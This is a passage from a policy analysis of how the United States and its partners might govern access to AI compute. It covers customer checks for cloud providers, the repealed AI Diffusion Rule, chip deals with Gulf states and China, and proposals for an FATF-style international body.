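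Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, expects other countries to object to American customer-check duties on their data centres, because the duties would cost them revenue and extend American authority over infrastructure on their soil. A matching national law would address the objection about authority, since the host country's own parliament would have imposed the duty, but not the one about revenue. The governments easiest to align with also may not be the ones whose data centres most worry American officials. Tan reports that American cloud companies are investing more than $21 billion in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, none of which was among the partners that Egan and Heim wanted to approach first.

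### How the allies have changed since 2023

In 2023, when Egan and Heim described the European Union's attitude, the EU was still negotiating its AI Act, and the draft set no requirements based on the amount of compute. They expected Europeans to be reluctant to discuss more restrictions, and advised Washington to stress how little customer checks would cost. The final Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and gives its developer extra duties. The EU has thus accepted the principle of regulating by compute, although these duties fall on developers and not on the companies that rent them chips.

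Europe has become less willing to follow an American lead. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department issued an order on national security grounds that led Anthropic to suspend access to two of its most powerful models for users in Europe and elsewhere. Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026) reports the European Commission's response. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, called Europe "a trusted partner" and said the episode underlined its need for technological sovereignty, according to *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026) reports that on 30 November, eleven days after the remote access rule took effect, the EU told Washington not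 to impose its China chip restrictions on Europe.

An ally that refuses American rules could still accept common ones. A European customer-check law could even appeal to people who want technological sovereignty, because it would show European authorities who is using the American data centres on their territory, though they would probably want to write the law themselves.

Egan and Heim's judgement that Japan would respond mainly to national security has held up better. Jiji Press's *Japan, U.S., Britain, Others to Boost AI Supply Chain Security* (2026) describes a declaration that Japan, the United States, Britain and seven other countries signed, with China in mind, to protect sensitive technology and infrastructure behind AI. The US State Department released it on 15 November, the same day the Bureau of Industry and Security released the remote access rule. The Jiji report mentions no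 customer checks, and a declaration is much less specific than a rule with a threshold. In October 2026 the Thai news site RYT9, citing the Japanese agency Kyodo, reported that Japan also plans to amend its economic security law to make organisations with large stores of sensitive personal data notify the state before passing them on.

Even a security-minded ally, however, may differ greatly from Washington on rented compute. Tan reports that in December 2025 a Japanese cloud provider agreed to rent 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips to Tencent, a Chinese company headquartered in Shenzhen, for $1.2 billion. At Nvidia's published speeds, those chips total about 540 million TPP, or 45 times the American threshold. The deal was legal. Japan had restricted exports of chip-making equipment since 2023 but evidently was not ready to restrict rentals to Chinese companies as well.

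Britain was wary of burdening business in 2023, and Egan and Heim hoped that Microsoft, which had already called for customer checks, could help persuade it. The British government has since put more emphasis on security, at least in name, by renaming its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Canada's proposed AI and Data Act, which Egan and Heim saw as an opening for customer checks, lapsed when Parliament's session ended in January 2025. Australia said publicly in 2023 that a market of its size would benefit from rules consistent with those overseas. That is still a reason for it to align, although its National AI Plan of December 2025 relies mostly on existing laws. South Korea, which Egan and Heim did not list, has had an AI law in force since January 2026, with safety duties for developers of models above 10^26 FLOP.

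It is uncertain whether any of these governments is preparing a know-your-customer (KYC) rule for compute providers or its own version of the remote access rule. One clear allied control on rented compute is in the sanctions that the EU adopted in October 2025, which restrict the supply of AI and high-performance computing services to Russia. European law can therefore restrict remote computing services when member states agree on whom to refuse, but they have no such agreement on China.

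### Reporting to the customer's own government

Sending a European customer's details to the US government may conflict with European privacy law. Heim and colleagues propose a way to avoid this with close allies. The United States would still require its providers to check and report large customers, but under an agreement with Germany, for example, a provider could meet that requirement by reporting German customers to the German government. The United States could make the arrangement conditional on some exchange of information.

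This eases the privacy problem because the most personal information can stay within the customer's legal system. Directors' home addresses and copies of their identity documents would go to an authority that must follow the privacy law of the customer's country, and the customer could challenge it in the courts there. The US government might receive only the company's name, the size of the order and the result of the check. The two governments would still need a legal basis for that smaller transfer, but most of it would concern a company, not individuals.

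The arrangement also reduces developers' fear of revealing commercial plans to a foreign government, which can learn from a report on a large training run roughly what a competitor is building and when it will finish. Heim and colleagues warn that states would have strong incentives to misuse such access. They cite China's 2017 National Intelligence Law, which obliges Chinese companies to help the intelligence services when told to, and American orders in 2022 that gave the US government access to more than 42,000 Microsoft accounts. A developer may trust its own government no more than it trusts Washington, but it already has to deal with its own.

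Heim and colleagues also see the proposal as an incentive for countries to adopt a consistent scheme. Reports on a country's companies would go to its own government if it adopts one, and to Washington if it does not.

Its weak point is the word "domiciled", because a company can choose where to register. The report on the Singapore start-up with a Chinese holding company would presumably go to Singapore, which may not know who controls the holding company. A home government may also be the least willing to act against a company it regards as a national champion. Nobody in Washington would propose sending reports on Chinese customers to Beijing, so reports on the customers it is most important to deny would need a different channel anyway.

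### What the rules would have to share

Partners would first need a common threshold, and they do not yet measure the same thing. The November rule sets its threshold by speed, at 12,000,000 TPP. The EU and South Korea count the total operations in a training run, and South Korea's threshold is ten times the EU's. A customer just over the American threshold, with its chips working at 40% of top speed, would take almost 13 months to reach the European threshold and more than ten years to reach the Korean one. The simplest solution may be to use both measures, so that speed triggers the identity check when the customer places the order, and the running total of operations triggers the report. Partners would also have to agree on what share of top speed to assume and on how to update the thresholds together, since they would no longer match if one country changed its own alone.

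Allies' identity checks need to use the same documents and, above all, the same definition of an owner. Egan and Heim would record anyone who owns at least 25% of a company. The November rule depends instead on where the ultimate parent is headquartered, so a Chinese investor with 30% would be recorded under their proposal but would have no effect under the rule. Providers also need registers to verify customers' answers. Egan and Heim counted on an American requirement, due to start in January 2024, for companies to disclose their owners to the Treasury. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. A German authority looking up the owner of an American customer would now find less than Egan and Heim expected in 2023, which weakens the United States' position when it asks other countries for better records.

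Lists of high-risk customers are harder to share. Besides names on American lists, Egan and Heim's profile includes companies from countries on the blacklist of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body for anti-money-laundering standards. Few allies would object to the three countries on it in 2023, which were North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. The profile also covers companies whose senior managers are currently affiliated with research institutions in a "country of concern", and many European universities and companies would fit that description if the country is China. However, lists can differ and still be compatible. Each country could keep its own list and tell the others about a match, without requiring anyone to refuse the customer.

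Partners setting up a reporting channel have to agree on who receives a report, what it contains and how soon it arrives. The American proposal of January 2024 gave providers 15 days to report. Heim and colleagues also suggest a much lighter version in which providers keep the detailed records themselves and report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. That version would suit privacy regulators but be less useful to a government that wants to follow frontier AI development, because most large training runs violate no rules and would go unreported.

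Recognition means that one country accepts a customer check done under another's rules, so a provider with data centres in twelve countries does not need twelve compliance programmes. This saves duplicate work, but it makes each government depend on the others' enforcement. American banks largely ignored their reporting duties for over a decade while regulators overlooked the violations, and a government that had recognised those banks' checks would have been relying on rules that were rarely followed. A serious agreement would let partners inspect each other's supervision and withdraw recognition if that supervision is poor.

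Adding up one customer's use across providers and countries is the most technical requirement. Heim and colleagues think splitting a project among providers is harder than it sounds. A new generation of models tends to need about ten times the compute of the last. If the threshold is just above what today's models need, a developer would have to spread the next one over more than ten providers to stay below it everywhere, and few providers are large enough. The argument depends on a high threshold. Under the American speed limit, equivalent to only about 760 H100s, far more companies could supply a share, although training across unconnected sites would be slow.

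To catch such splitting, providers need to recognise when they have the same customer. Tax numbers differ by country, but financial regulators already use a 20-character Legal Entity Identifier for companies worldwide. Egan and Heim mention private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two providers find the customers they have in common without revealing the others. They also note that American competition authorities have said properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information is unlikely to break the law. An international scheme would need similar assurances from competition authorities elsewhere. Even then, a customer with two shell companies would have two identifiers, and only the ownership check could link them.

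### A German customer in Finland

A German developer with German owners rents 8,000 H100s for 120 days from an American provider, which keeps the chips in a data centre in Finland. The chips would perform about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP in that time at 40% of top speed. That is above the EU's figure and the likely training compute of GPT-4, but below South Korea's figure.

The November rule requires little of the provider for this order. The order comes to about 127 million TPP, more than ten times the threshold, so the provider has to make sure that the customer has no Chinese parent. Once it has done so, nothing about the customer requires it to get a licence, and the rule does not require it to report the training run to anyone. The first column of the table therefore uses the customer check that Washington proposed in January 2024. The column assumes that the German company contracts directly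 with the American provider, not with a European subsidiary, and that the run counts as "large", a word the proposal left undefined.

| | US-only customer check | Recognition of equivalent rules | Home-country reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks the customer? | the provider, under American rules | the provider, once, under European rules that Washington accepts | the provider, under requirements agreed between Washington and Berlin |
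| Who learns of the training run? | the US Commerce Department | a European authority; Washington if the agreement says so | the German government, which passes agreed details to Washington |
| Who can cut off access? | Washington, through the American provider | the European authority; Washington keeps its power over the provider | Washington; Berlin only if it can give orders to a provider in Finland |
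| Who may be left out? | Berlin and Helsinki | Washington | Helsinki |

A treaty could combine recognition, which determines whose standards the provider follows, with home-country reporting, which determines which government receives the report. The US government would keep the power to stop a run under either arrangement, because the provider is an American company. Under home-country reporting, the German government could be the first to learn of a dangerous run and still have to ask the United States or Finland to stop it. The agreement would have to specify who decides, how quickly, and what happens to the customer's work in the meantime. It should probably also require that Finland receive a copy of the report, since only Finnish inspectors can enter the data center.

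The advantage of alignment is clearer if the developer splits its order, renting 4,000 chips in Finland and 4,000 from a French company that owns its hardware and uses no American capacity. Each half is about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, so neither provider would see a project on the scale of GPT-4. The American proposal would not have covered the French company. Under matching rules, both providers would record the customer under the same identifier, and an authority with access to both records could add the halves together.

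### Partners who want different things

Suppose a Chinese group buys the German developer halfway through the contract, and the German government approves the sale. Nothing important has changed for a safety regulator, since the model and the precautions are the same, but under the November rule the provider now needs an American licence to continue. If the United States had recognised European checks as equivalent, it would have to decide whether a check still counted as equivalent if it correctly identified the Chinese parent but allowed the service to continue.

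Partners could avoid this by agreeing on the check and leaving the decision to each government. Banks already work this way. A bank in Frankfurt identifies its customers under much the same international standards as a bank in New York, but applies a European sanctions list that differs from the American one. For compute, Washington would at least learn that the owner had changed. Berlin might hesitate to share this if it expected that doing so would end a contract that is lawful in Germany, and could insist that Washington use shared records only for safety. An American government whose own rule is meant to deny access would find that condition hard to accept.

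Some partners may instead want to deny compute to China without asking safety questions of anyone else. Their rules would screen customers for Chinese parent companies but would not cover the German developer's original order, however capable the model. Europe could go further within its own territory, because the AI Act already places duties on developers, and providers' records would help to check what developers declare. But European regulators cannot see training runs in Virginia. Heim and colleagues observed in 2024 that the most advanced AI research took place at, or together with, the largest cloud companies, most of which are American.

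Europe therefore depends more on the United States than the reverse. The United States can block access to many chips without European help, at least while it controls their supply, but a safety scheme without the United States would leave out much of frontier AI development. A European negotiator might offer cooperation on Chinese-owned customers in exchange for reports on large American training runs. Washington would first have to restore the duty to report such runs to the Commerce Department, which President Biden's 2023 order had imposed on American developers before it was revoked.

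## The view that chip access should be traded for oversight

On this view, the United States should give countries and companies easier access to advanced American chips if they accept security standards, screen their customers and report on their data centres. The United States would not have to wait for foreign parliaments to pass matching laws, and its partners would get chips they badly want in return for accepting oversight.

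### Why an incentive might work better than a ban

Under a ban, the Malaysian government has little reason to inspect a data centre that is trying not to get caught. If the country's next 50,000 chips depend on clean audits, the operator has a reason to keep good records and the government has a reason to inspect, because one dishonest company could cause the others to lose their supply.

Trading chip access for oversight can also produce better information than licence applications, which companies with something to hide tend to avoid. If a government caps the chips available to anyone outside the scheme, most large operators will want to join and be audited.

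At least one precedent is encouraging. In 2024 G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, agreed to remove Huawei equipment and cut its ties to China while it sought American chips and a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft. A ban on sales to G42 might have kept the chips out of Abu Dhabi, but it would not have removed the Huawei equipment. Still, G42 was a single company with close links to its government, and it wanted the chips unusually strongly.

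The bargain also has a commercial motive. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* infers that one aim of the Biden administration's version was to make other countries dependent on American AI infrastructure and standards before China could make enough chips to offer an alternative. A partner may resent that dependence, but the conditions would be hard to enforce without it.

### What the AI Diffusion Rule offered

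The fullest attempt to trade chip access for oversight was the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published on 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office. It put 18 allies in a top tier, kept the arms-embargoed countries at the bottom, and placed everyone else in the middle with limited access. The table lists the main terms, taken from the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and the rule itself. Quantities are in approximate H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing power.

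| Buyer | Chips available | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Company based and buying in an allied country | no limit | a certificate on use and resale |
| Small buyer in the middle tier | about 1,700 a year | no licence needed |
| All other ordinary buyers in a middle-tier country, together | 50,000 | licences |
| The same buyers, if their government signs an arrangement with Washington | 100,000 | government aligns its export controls, technology security and clean-energy efforts |
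| Trusted operator for one country | 320,000 over two years | security standards, audits, reports and a government arrangement |
| Trusted operator worldwide | up to 7% of its own computing power in each middle-tier country | security standards, audits, reports and location limits |

The text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* includes a customer check even for the 18 allies, although the White House described sales to them as unrestricted. The buyer had to certify that it would not, without permission from BIS, rent out the chips to train the most advanced closed models for companies based outside the allied group. The seller had to send this certificate to BIS once the buyer's total reached 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s. A cloud company in an allied country would therefore have had to know where its largest customers were headquartered and roughly what they were training.

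These closed models were those trained with more than 10^26 operations whose developers do not release the weights (the trained model files). The national cap alone would not have prevented such training. A single cluster of all 50,000 chips allowed to a country, running at 40% of top speed, would perform 10^26 operations in about 58 days. BIS therefore needed conditions on how operators used the chips as well as a cap on their number.

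### What a trusted operator had to accept

Both the worldwide and national statuses in the table were forms of "validated end user" (VEU) authorisation, which let an operator import chips without a licence for each shipment. BIS's conditions for these operators filled 19 numbered paragraphs and were much stricter than an ordinary customer check.

An operator had to be free of ties to Chinese military and intelligence bodies and to have removed advanced chips made by Chinese companies from its supply chain. It also had to report Chinese shareholdings and debts. Operators listed on a stock exchange in an allied country were exempt only from reporting stakes below 1% or $1 million, whichever was lower. By comparison, Egan and Heim's scheme would record owners with stakes of 25% or more.

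Under the security rules, an outside assessor had to certify each year that the data centres met a demanding American government standard. Server rooms could not have windows, and the site needed either a roving guard patrol at all hours or an alarm system with a 15-minute response. Operators also needed a plan to prevent anyone, presumably including the host government, from seizing the chips.

Every February and August, the operator had to tell BIS how many advanced chips of each type it had in each facility, and account for any that had been lost, resold or moved. It had to keep records for five years and let BIS audit them. If it broke the terms, it could lose the status in one country or everywhere, along with future chips. These duties would have shown Washington where the hardware was, but they did not include routine reports on training runs, so a safety regulator would still have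 known little about the models.

Carnegie Endowment (2025) judged that the worldwide status still let American technology companies make large investments in most of the world without a licence for each project. However, the status limited where they could put their chips. An American operator with a million H100-equivalents had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States. It could put at most 250,000 outside the allied countries, and at most 70,000 in any single non-allied country, so it would have needed at least four such countries to use its full allowance. To put 10,000 more chips in Malaysia after reaching the limit there, it would have had to add about 133,000 elsewhere.

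Percentage limits favour the largest companies. Under the 7% limit, the German cloud company from the earlier example would have needed about 286,000 chips worldwide to place its 20,000 in Malaysia. Few companies outside the United States own that many. The German company could have applied for the national status in Malaysia instead, but that depended on an arrangement between governments.

The operator's customer, the Singapore start-up with a Chinese parent, might have kept its access for some time. The trusted-operator terms prohibited training a model above 10^26 operations for a company from outside the allied group without permission, but the start-up would have needed almost five months to reach that limit with 20,000 H100s. The terms also expressly allowed customers to run finished models. The operator still had to do due diligence on its users and keep out military and intelligence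 organisations. But if the start-up was an ordinary commercial company with a three-month contract, the terms apparently did not require the operator to refuse it.

### The objections, and eighteen months without enforcement

The rule met immediate opposition. The European Commission objected that it restricted some EU members, since only ten of the 27 were among the 18 allies. Poland, Switzerland, Singapore and Israel were all in the middle tier. The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) argued that the rule would create a two-tier world, was "very unlikely to work" and might achieve the opposite of its aims. Harithas (2025), in *The AI Diffusion Framework*, called the rule "sweeping" and "interventionist", since Washington would decide who could import chips, how many, where they could put them and how they had to secure them.

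Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reports that Nvidia also opposed the rule. Nvidia had the most to lose from a cap on chip sales, so the partners' complaint deserves more weight. The tiers reflected how close a country was to Washington, especially on China, rather than how well it supervised its data centres. The White House offered to double the cap for middle-tier governments that aligned their controls, but not to move them to the top tier. That is a poor incentive for a country such as Poland, which belonged to the EU and NATO but had less access than Germany.

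Commerce announced on 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive". The same day, it issued guidance that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world would violate American export controls. The administration thus withdrew its published terms for trading chip access for oversight while trying to block use of the main alternative to American chips.

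Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, whether Commerce could stop enforcing the rule by press release. GAO answered a year after the announcement, in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). Under the Congressional Review Act, an agency must send a new rule to both houses of Congress and the head of GAO before it takes effect. Congress then has 60 days to reject it using special procedures. Commerce argued that its announcement was only the first step towards a formal repeal. GAO agreed that the planned repeal was not yet ready for review, but concluded that the order not to enforce the existing rule was final and itself counted as a rule.

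BIS had not sent the announcement to Congress, according to the law firm Pillsbury. GAO cannot compel an agency to enforce a regulation, so its decision did not restore the bargain. The Diffusion Rule was still law, and Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026) noted at midyear that the text remained in the Code of Federal Regulations. But an operator that spent money on guards and audits to meet the rule's terms had no reason to expect anything in return.

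BIS formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, in the same document as the remote access rule. According to Morrison Foerster, the repeal covers several licence exceptions and the control on model weights. Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an investor newsletter, adds that BIS also removed the VEU framework for data centres. If that is right, the United States no longer offers foreign operators a standing status they can earn by meeting published conditions.

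### The worldwide permit that Washington withdrew

The administration had tried to write a replacement earlier in 2026. BIS sent a rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House for review on 26 February and withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The government's regulatory agenda described the rule's purpose as a "more streamlined framework" for deploying American AI technology securely abroad. According to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026), the draft would have required American approval to export AI chips anywhere in the world. An official called it a draft and said discussions had been preliminary.

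The withdrawal matters because such a bargain needs a licence requirement to which Washington can attach conditions. The November repeal restored the older licence requirements, which cover China, the Gulf states and some other countries, and BIS added five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore. Poland is not one of them, so a Polish company with no Chinese owners or large Chinese customers can apparently now buy chips without a licence. This is good for Poland, but it means Washington can't offer such companies access to chips in exchange for oversight.

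A small part of the bargain remains for American companies, whose exemption in the five added countries gives them access in exchange for reports on shipments. According to Gayed, the first monthly report is due on 1 December 2026.

### The Gulf agreements

The Trump administration's largest bargains are with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. During the president's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the American and Emirati governments announced plans for a five-gigawatt data-centre campus. The UAE promised to bring its national security rules closer to American ones, to prevent the diversion of American technology, and to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the UAE. The campus's computing power was to go to American cloud companies and other approved providers, with both governments regulating access.

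In November 2025, the United States signed an AI partnership with Saudi Arabia, and the Commerce Department allowed G42, an Emirati AI company, and Humain, a Saudi state-owned one, to each buy up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips or their equivalent. Commerce made the approvals conditional on strict security and reporting requirements. The November 2026 rule did not replace these licences for particular buyers with a general permission, because Saudi Arabia and the UAE are both in one of the groups that need a licence for advanced chips.

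The customer checks are hard to assess. Reserving capacity for approved providers is a form of screening, and a fairly strong one if an American company runs the machines. But approving a provider does not determine which customers it may serve. Neither agreement seems to have come with public rules on which documents a customer must show, what shareholding triggers a closer look, or what size of order a provider must report. It is also unclear how many of the chips have been delivered and whether anyone outside the companies has inspected how they are used.

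### The American AI exports programme and Pax Silica

Two broader initiatives could in principle make these individual deals more uniform. One is the American AI exports programme, which President Trump ordered in July 2025 to promote "full-stack" packages of chips, data-centre equipment, models, applications and security measures abroad. Groups of companies propose packages for particular countries and can receive government support such as loans and diplomatic help.

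Under the president's order, each package must include measures to secure the AI systems and comply with existing export controls and American rules on end users and outbound investment. But the order does not create a new customer check. Commerce opened a consultation on the programme in October 2025, and no common screening standard for the packages has become public since then. The programme could still help with oversight, because Washington can offer government financing to countries that need no export licence, and a lender can require regular audits as easily as an export-control agency can. For now, though, the programme seems mainly intended to sell American technology.

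Pax Silica is a group that the US State Department launched in December 2025 to secure the supply chain for AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia were among the first countries to sign its declaration, and Qatar, the UAE and India joined in early 2026. The declaration is a political commitment to cooperate and to protect sensitive technology. It does not require compute providers to carry out know-your-customer (KYC) checks or promise members any chips.

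Membership did not protect Singapore from tighter controls. It signed the declaration at the start, and eleven months later BIS put it on the list of five countries that need licences because of the risk of diversion. Washington may have had good reasons, given the suspicions about the Singapore company Megaspeed. But if a government joins a group to show that it is trustworthy and then faces tighter controls, others will wonder what they would gain by joining.

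### Conditions on remote users in China

The most detailed written terms for customer screening are now in the policy for selling chips to China. In January 2026, BIS replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200. The text in the Federal Register (2026) sets out how buyers must screen remote users.

The exporter has to obtain a description of the buyer's KYC procedures and send it to BIS. Those procedures must keep out military and intelligence users and organisations on the Entity List, even if they only want to use the chips remotely. If the buyer intends to rent out the chips, the exporter also has to list the intended remote customers that are in, or have their headquarters or ultimate parent in, China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela. If the buyer is a cloud company in Shenzhen, the exporter will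 have to list nearly all its intended remote customers.

Another condition bars the buyer and its customers from transferring the weights of a model trained on the chips to any user not named in the application, unless BIS agrees. Many Chinese developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Read literally, the condition would prevent them from doing so with a model trained on these chips, although BIS may not have intended that.

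The hardware is easier to verify than the customers. The outside laboratory that tests the shipments must be American and have no financial interest in the sale, and BIS can disqualify it at any time. No independent body has to test whether the Chinese buyer's screening works. BIS promises to confirm "relevant elements" of what exporters certify, using whatever methods it considers appropriate. But exporters learn about remote users mainly from the buyer, and American officials cannot inspect a Chinese data centre without Beijing's cooperation.

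Under these terms, BIS would review a request for H200s from a Chinese company with no military ties case by case if the chips were for a data centre in Shenzhen, but would apply a presumption of denial if the data centre were in Malaysia. An arrangement designed mainly for oversight would probably treat the Malaysian request more leniently, because inspectors could visit that site much more easily.

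### One standard or many

These bargains have not produced a common standard. A Saudi buyer follows the terms of its licence, a Chinese buyer must disclose its remote customers in advance, and an American company in Malaysia needs its exporter to report shipments. The Diffusion Rule had many faults, but under it operators in Brazil and India could read the same 19 paragraphs and prepare for the same audit.

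Individual deals let Washington ask more of a buyer with a history of Chinese partnerships than of a university, and adjust the terms as it learns. But separate deals are hard to combine. A provider with sites in Abu Dhabi, Riyadh and Johor may need three compliance programmes, and a customer refused at one site can try the next, because the published terms do not require sites to share information about refusals.

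Secrecy makes this worse because a third government cannot recognise a customer check as equivalent to its own if it cannot read the requirements. Congress also cannot easily tell whether a buyer received its chips for good security or for a promise to invest in the United States. Commerce can still check private licence conditions, and some, such as a site's guard arrangements, should stay private. Washington could publish the customer checks and reporting duties and keep the rest confidential, as the Diffusion Rule largely did.

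### After the chips arrive

The supplying side loses leverage with each delivery. Suppose an operator expects 100,000 chips in four equal batches. Before the first batch arrives, it could lose the whole order by breaking the terms. After the third, it could lose only the remaining 25,000 chips, and the 75,000 it already has will keep working for years.

The threat of losing future chips deters a purely self-interested operator only when *p* × *F* is greater than *G*, where *p* is the chance that Washington discovers a breach and acts on it, *F* is the value of future chips to the operator, and *G* is the gain from the breach. If *p* is 10%, future supply has to be worth more than ten times the gain. Staged deliveries and new generations of chips help to keep *F* high, while a good Chinese alternative would lower it. Audits raise *p* only for the breaches they can detect. The half-yearly chip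 counts in the Diffusion Rule might reveal that 2,000 chips had left the building, but not that a forbidden customer was renting chips still inside it.

The US government keeps more control when an American company operates the data centre, as at the campus in Abu Dhabi, than when a foreign company owns and runs the chips, because it can order the American company to end a customer's access. But that control could become harder to use once American companies have spent billions of dollars on a campus in the Gulf, since cutting off supplies would hurt them as well as their hosts.

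The partner has to judge whether Washington will keep its promises. Governments had four months to prepare for the January 2025 terms before the United States abandoned them, and the draft replacement lasted about two weeks in review. A sensible government might respond by taking its chips early and delaying expensive reforms until it saw whether the terms would last, but Washington needs the reforms to come first.

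## The view that a standing international body is needed

One argument for a permanent international organisation to oversee compute is that governments that doubt Washington's promises might put more trust in rules that no single country can cancel. Supporters draw mostly on the examples of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets and assesses anti-money-laundering standards, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites.

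### From a short sketch to a global regime

Egan and Heim gave the idea only a paragraph. They wanted an intergovernmental organisation, modelled on FATF, where governments would share information about risks and align their standards for compute controls once the United States had won over its main partners. It would stick to practical matters and leave broader AI policy to groups such as the OECD. They did not propose that it review its members or name the worst performers, but those are FATF's most powerful tools, so a serious counterpart would presumably need them.

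Suppose such a body reviewed Malaysia, where the Singapore start-up from the earlier examples rents 20,000 chips. The reviewers would first check whether Malaysian law requires providers to identify the owners of large customers. They would then sample contracts to test whether providers had done so, which in the start-up's case means finding the Chinese holding company. If many files named the wrong owner, the body would put Malaysia on a public list until its supervision improved.

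Later plans go much further. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an International AI Agency that would write safety standards, spread the benefits of AI among its members and monitor their compliance. Members of a separate "Secure Chips Agreement" would enforce the standards by refusing to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant. A country could regain access by fixing its faults. Belfield leaves inspections of data centres until last because they are so contentious. The IAEA, founded in 1957, did not get its model agreement on inspections until the early 1970s.

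In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a regime that could stop dangerous training runs. It would combine a worldwide register of chips, customer checks, production limits and hardware that enforces a cap on the number of operations. They acknowledge that some of this hardware is not ready, and they do not assume that the political will exists. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes a simpler system with more member countries, in which continuous assessments of every country's participation would affect its international reputation.

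| Proposal | Tasks of the body | Pressure on countries that fall short | Members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim | share risk information, align standards | the United States could withhold chips | American partners first |
| Belfield | set standards, share benefits, monitor, eventually inspect | members refuse to export the most advanced chips | probably American allies, without China |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | cap training runs, register chips, audit their use | seizures, fines, hardware that blocks large runs | worldwide |
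| *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* | assess countries continuously | loss of reputation | as many countries as possible |

Customer checks are the core of the first plan and a small part of the third. FATF is the more useful precedent for customer checks because it has spent more than three decades getting governments to make private companies identify their customers.

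### How FATF gets its way without binding law

The G7 countries, the European Commission and eight other countries set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989. It now has 40 members and a network of nine regional bodies, according to America's Credit Unions' *The Who, What, When, Where and Why of FATF*. Its 40 Recommendations, which include customer checks, are not law. But more than 200 jurisdictions use them as a benchmark, according to PYMNTS's *FATF Warns ‘DeFi’ Label Is Leaving Centralized Platforms Outside AML Rules*. They bind a bank in Lagos only through Nigerian laws written to satisfy FATF.

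Countries then assess each other in what FATF calls mutual evaluations. The assessors grade the written law against each Recommendation on a four-step scale from "compliant" to "non-compliant". The third step, "partially compliant", means moderate shortcomings, according to a guide from the gambling regulator Isle of Man GSC. The assessors separately judge whether the system works in practice, for example whether banks find the true owners of companies and whether prosecutors win cases. In October 2025 FATF adopted the first two reports of a new round, on Belgium and Malaysia. This round puts more emphasis on results, according to FATF (2025).

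FATF can put a country with serious faults on one of two public lists. Countries on the "grey list" have agreed to an action plan with deadlines (FATF, 2026). The "black list" is for countries that have not done enough and do not cooperate. Of the three countries on it, FATF calls for countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, but only for extra checks on business with Myanmar. National regulators pass FATF's decisions on to banks. Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) carries one such notice, in which the US Treasury's financial crimes unit asks American institutions to consider FATF's position when they review their policies.

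The grey list does not itself restrict transactions. Most of the pressure comes from foreign banks, which may ask for more paperwork, delay payments or drop clients in a listed country because they fear fines or do not want the extra work.

Investigators also need a way to exchange information about particular customers. Most countries have a financial intelligence unit that receives banks' reports of suspicious transactions, and the Egmont Group connects these units. The group had 166 member units when Egan and Heim wrote in 2023. Germany's unit can ask Singapore's about a company, and Singapore's unit decides what to share.

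A compute version could help with the German developer who splits an order between Finland and France, because the two national units could combine their reports. But each half of the order would have to be large enough to trigger a report, and someone would need a reason to request the reports. Governments may also guard these reports more closely than bank reports because they are commercially sensitive.

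### Does a bad listing hurt?

Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, studied 89 emerging and developing economies using quarterly data from 2000 to 2017. They used lasso, a statistical method, to choose which of the many other possible causes of a fall in investment to control for. They found that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP when a country joined the grey list. Direct investment, portfolio investment and other flows such as bank loans each fell by roughly 3% of GDP. A rise in unrecorded flows suggested that some of the money had moved to informal channels, but not enough to explain the whole fall.

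In a newer study, *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, Lagarda and Verastegui (2026) estimated a much smaller drop in banking and capital inflows, of 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. When they compared the periods just before and after FATF published its decision, they found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. Their figures are lower partly because they tried to measure only what the formal listing adds, and banks often react while an evaluation is still under way. After a country left the list, inflows recovered by only 40% to 70% of the loss, perhaps because banking relationships take longer to rebuild than to end.

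Earlier research was mixed. Kida and Paetzold describe a study of 38 tax havens that found little systematic effect. They also describe one based on monthly payment messages between banks from 2004 to 2014, which found that listed countries received 7% to 10% fewer payments but sent about as many as before. The effect of a listing is hard to isolate in all of this work because FATF lists countries with weak institutions, and weak institutions also put off investors. The two most recent studies make a reasonable case that a listing reduces inflows, but the size of the effect is much less certain. Lagarda and Verastegui find it concentrated in emerging and developing economies.

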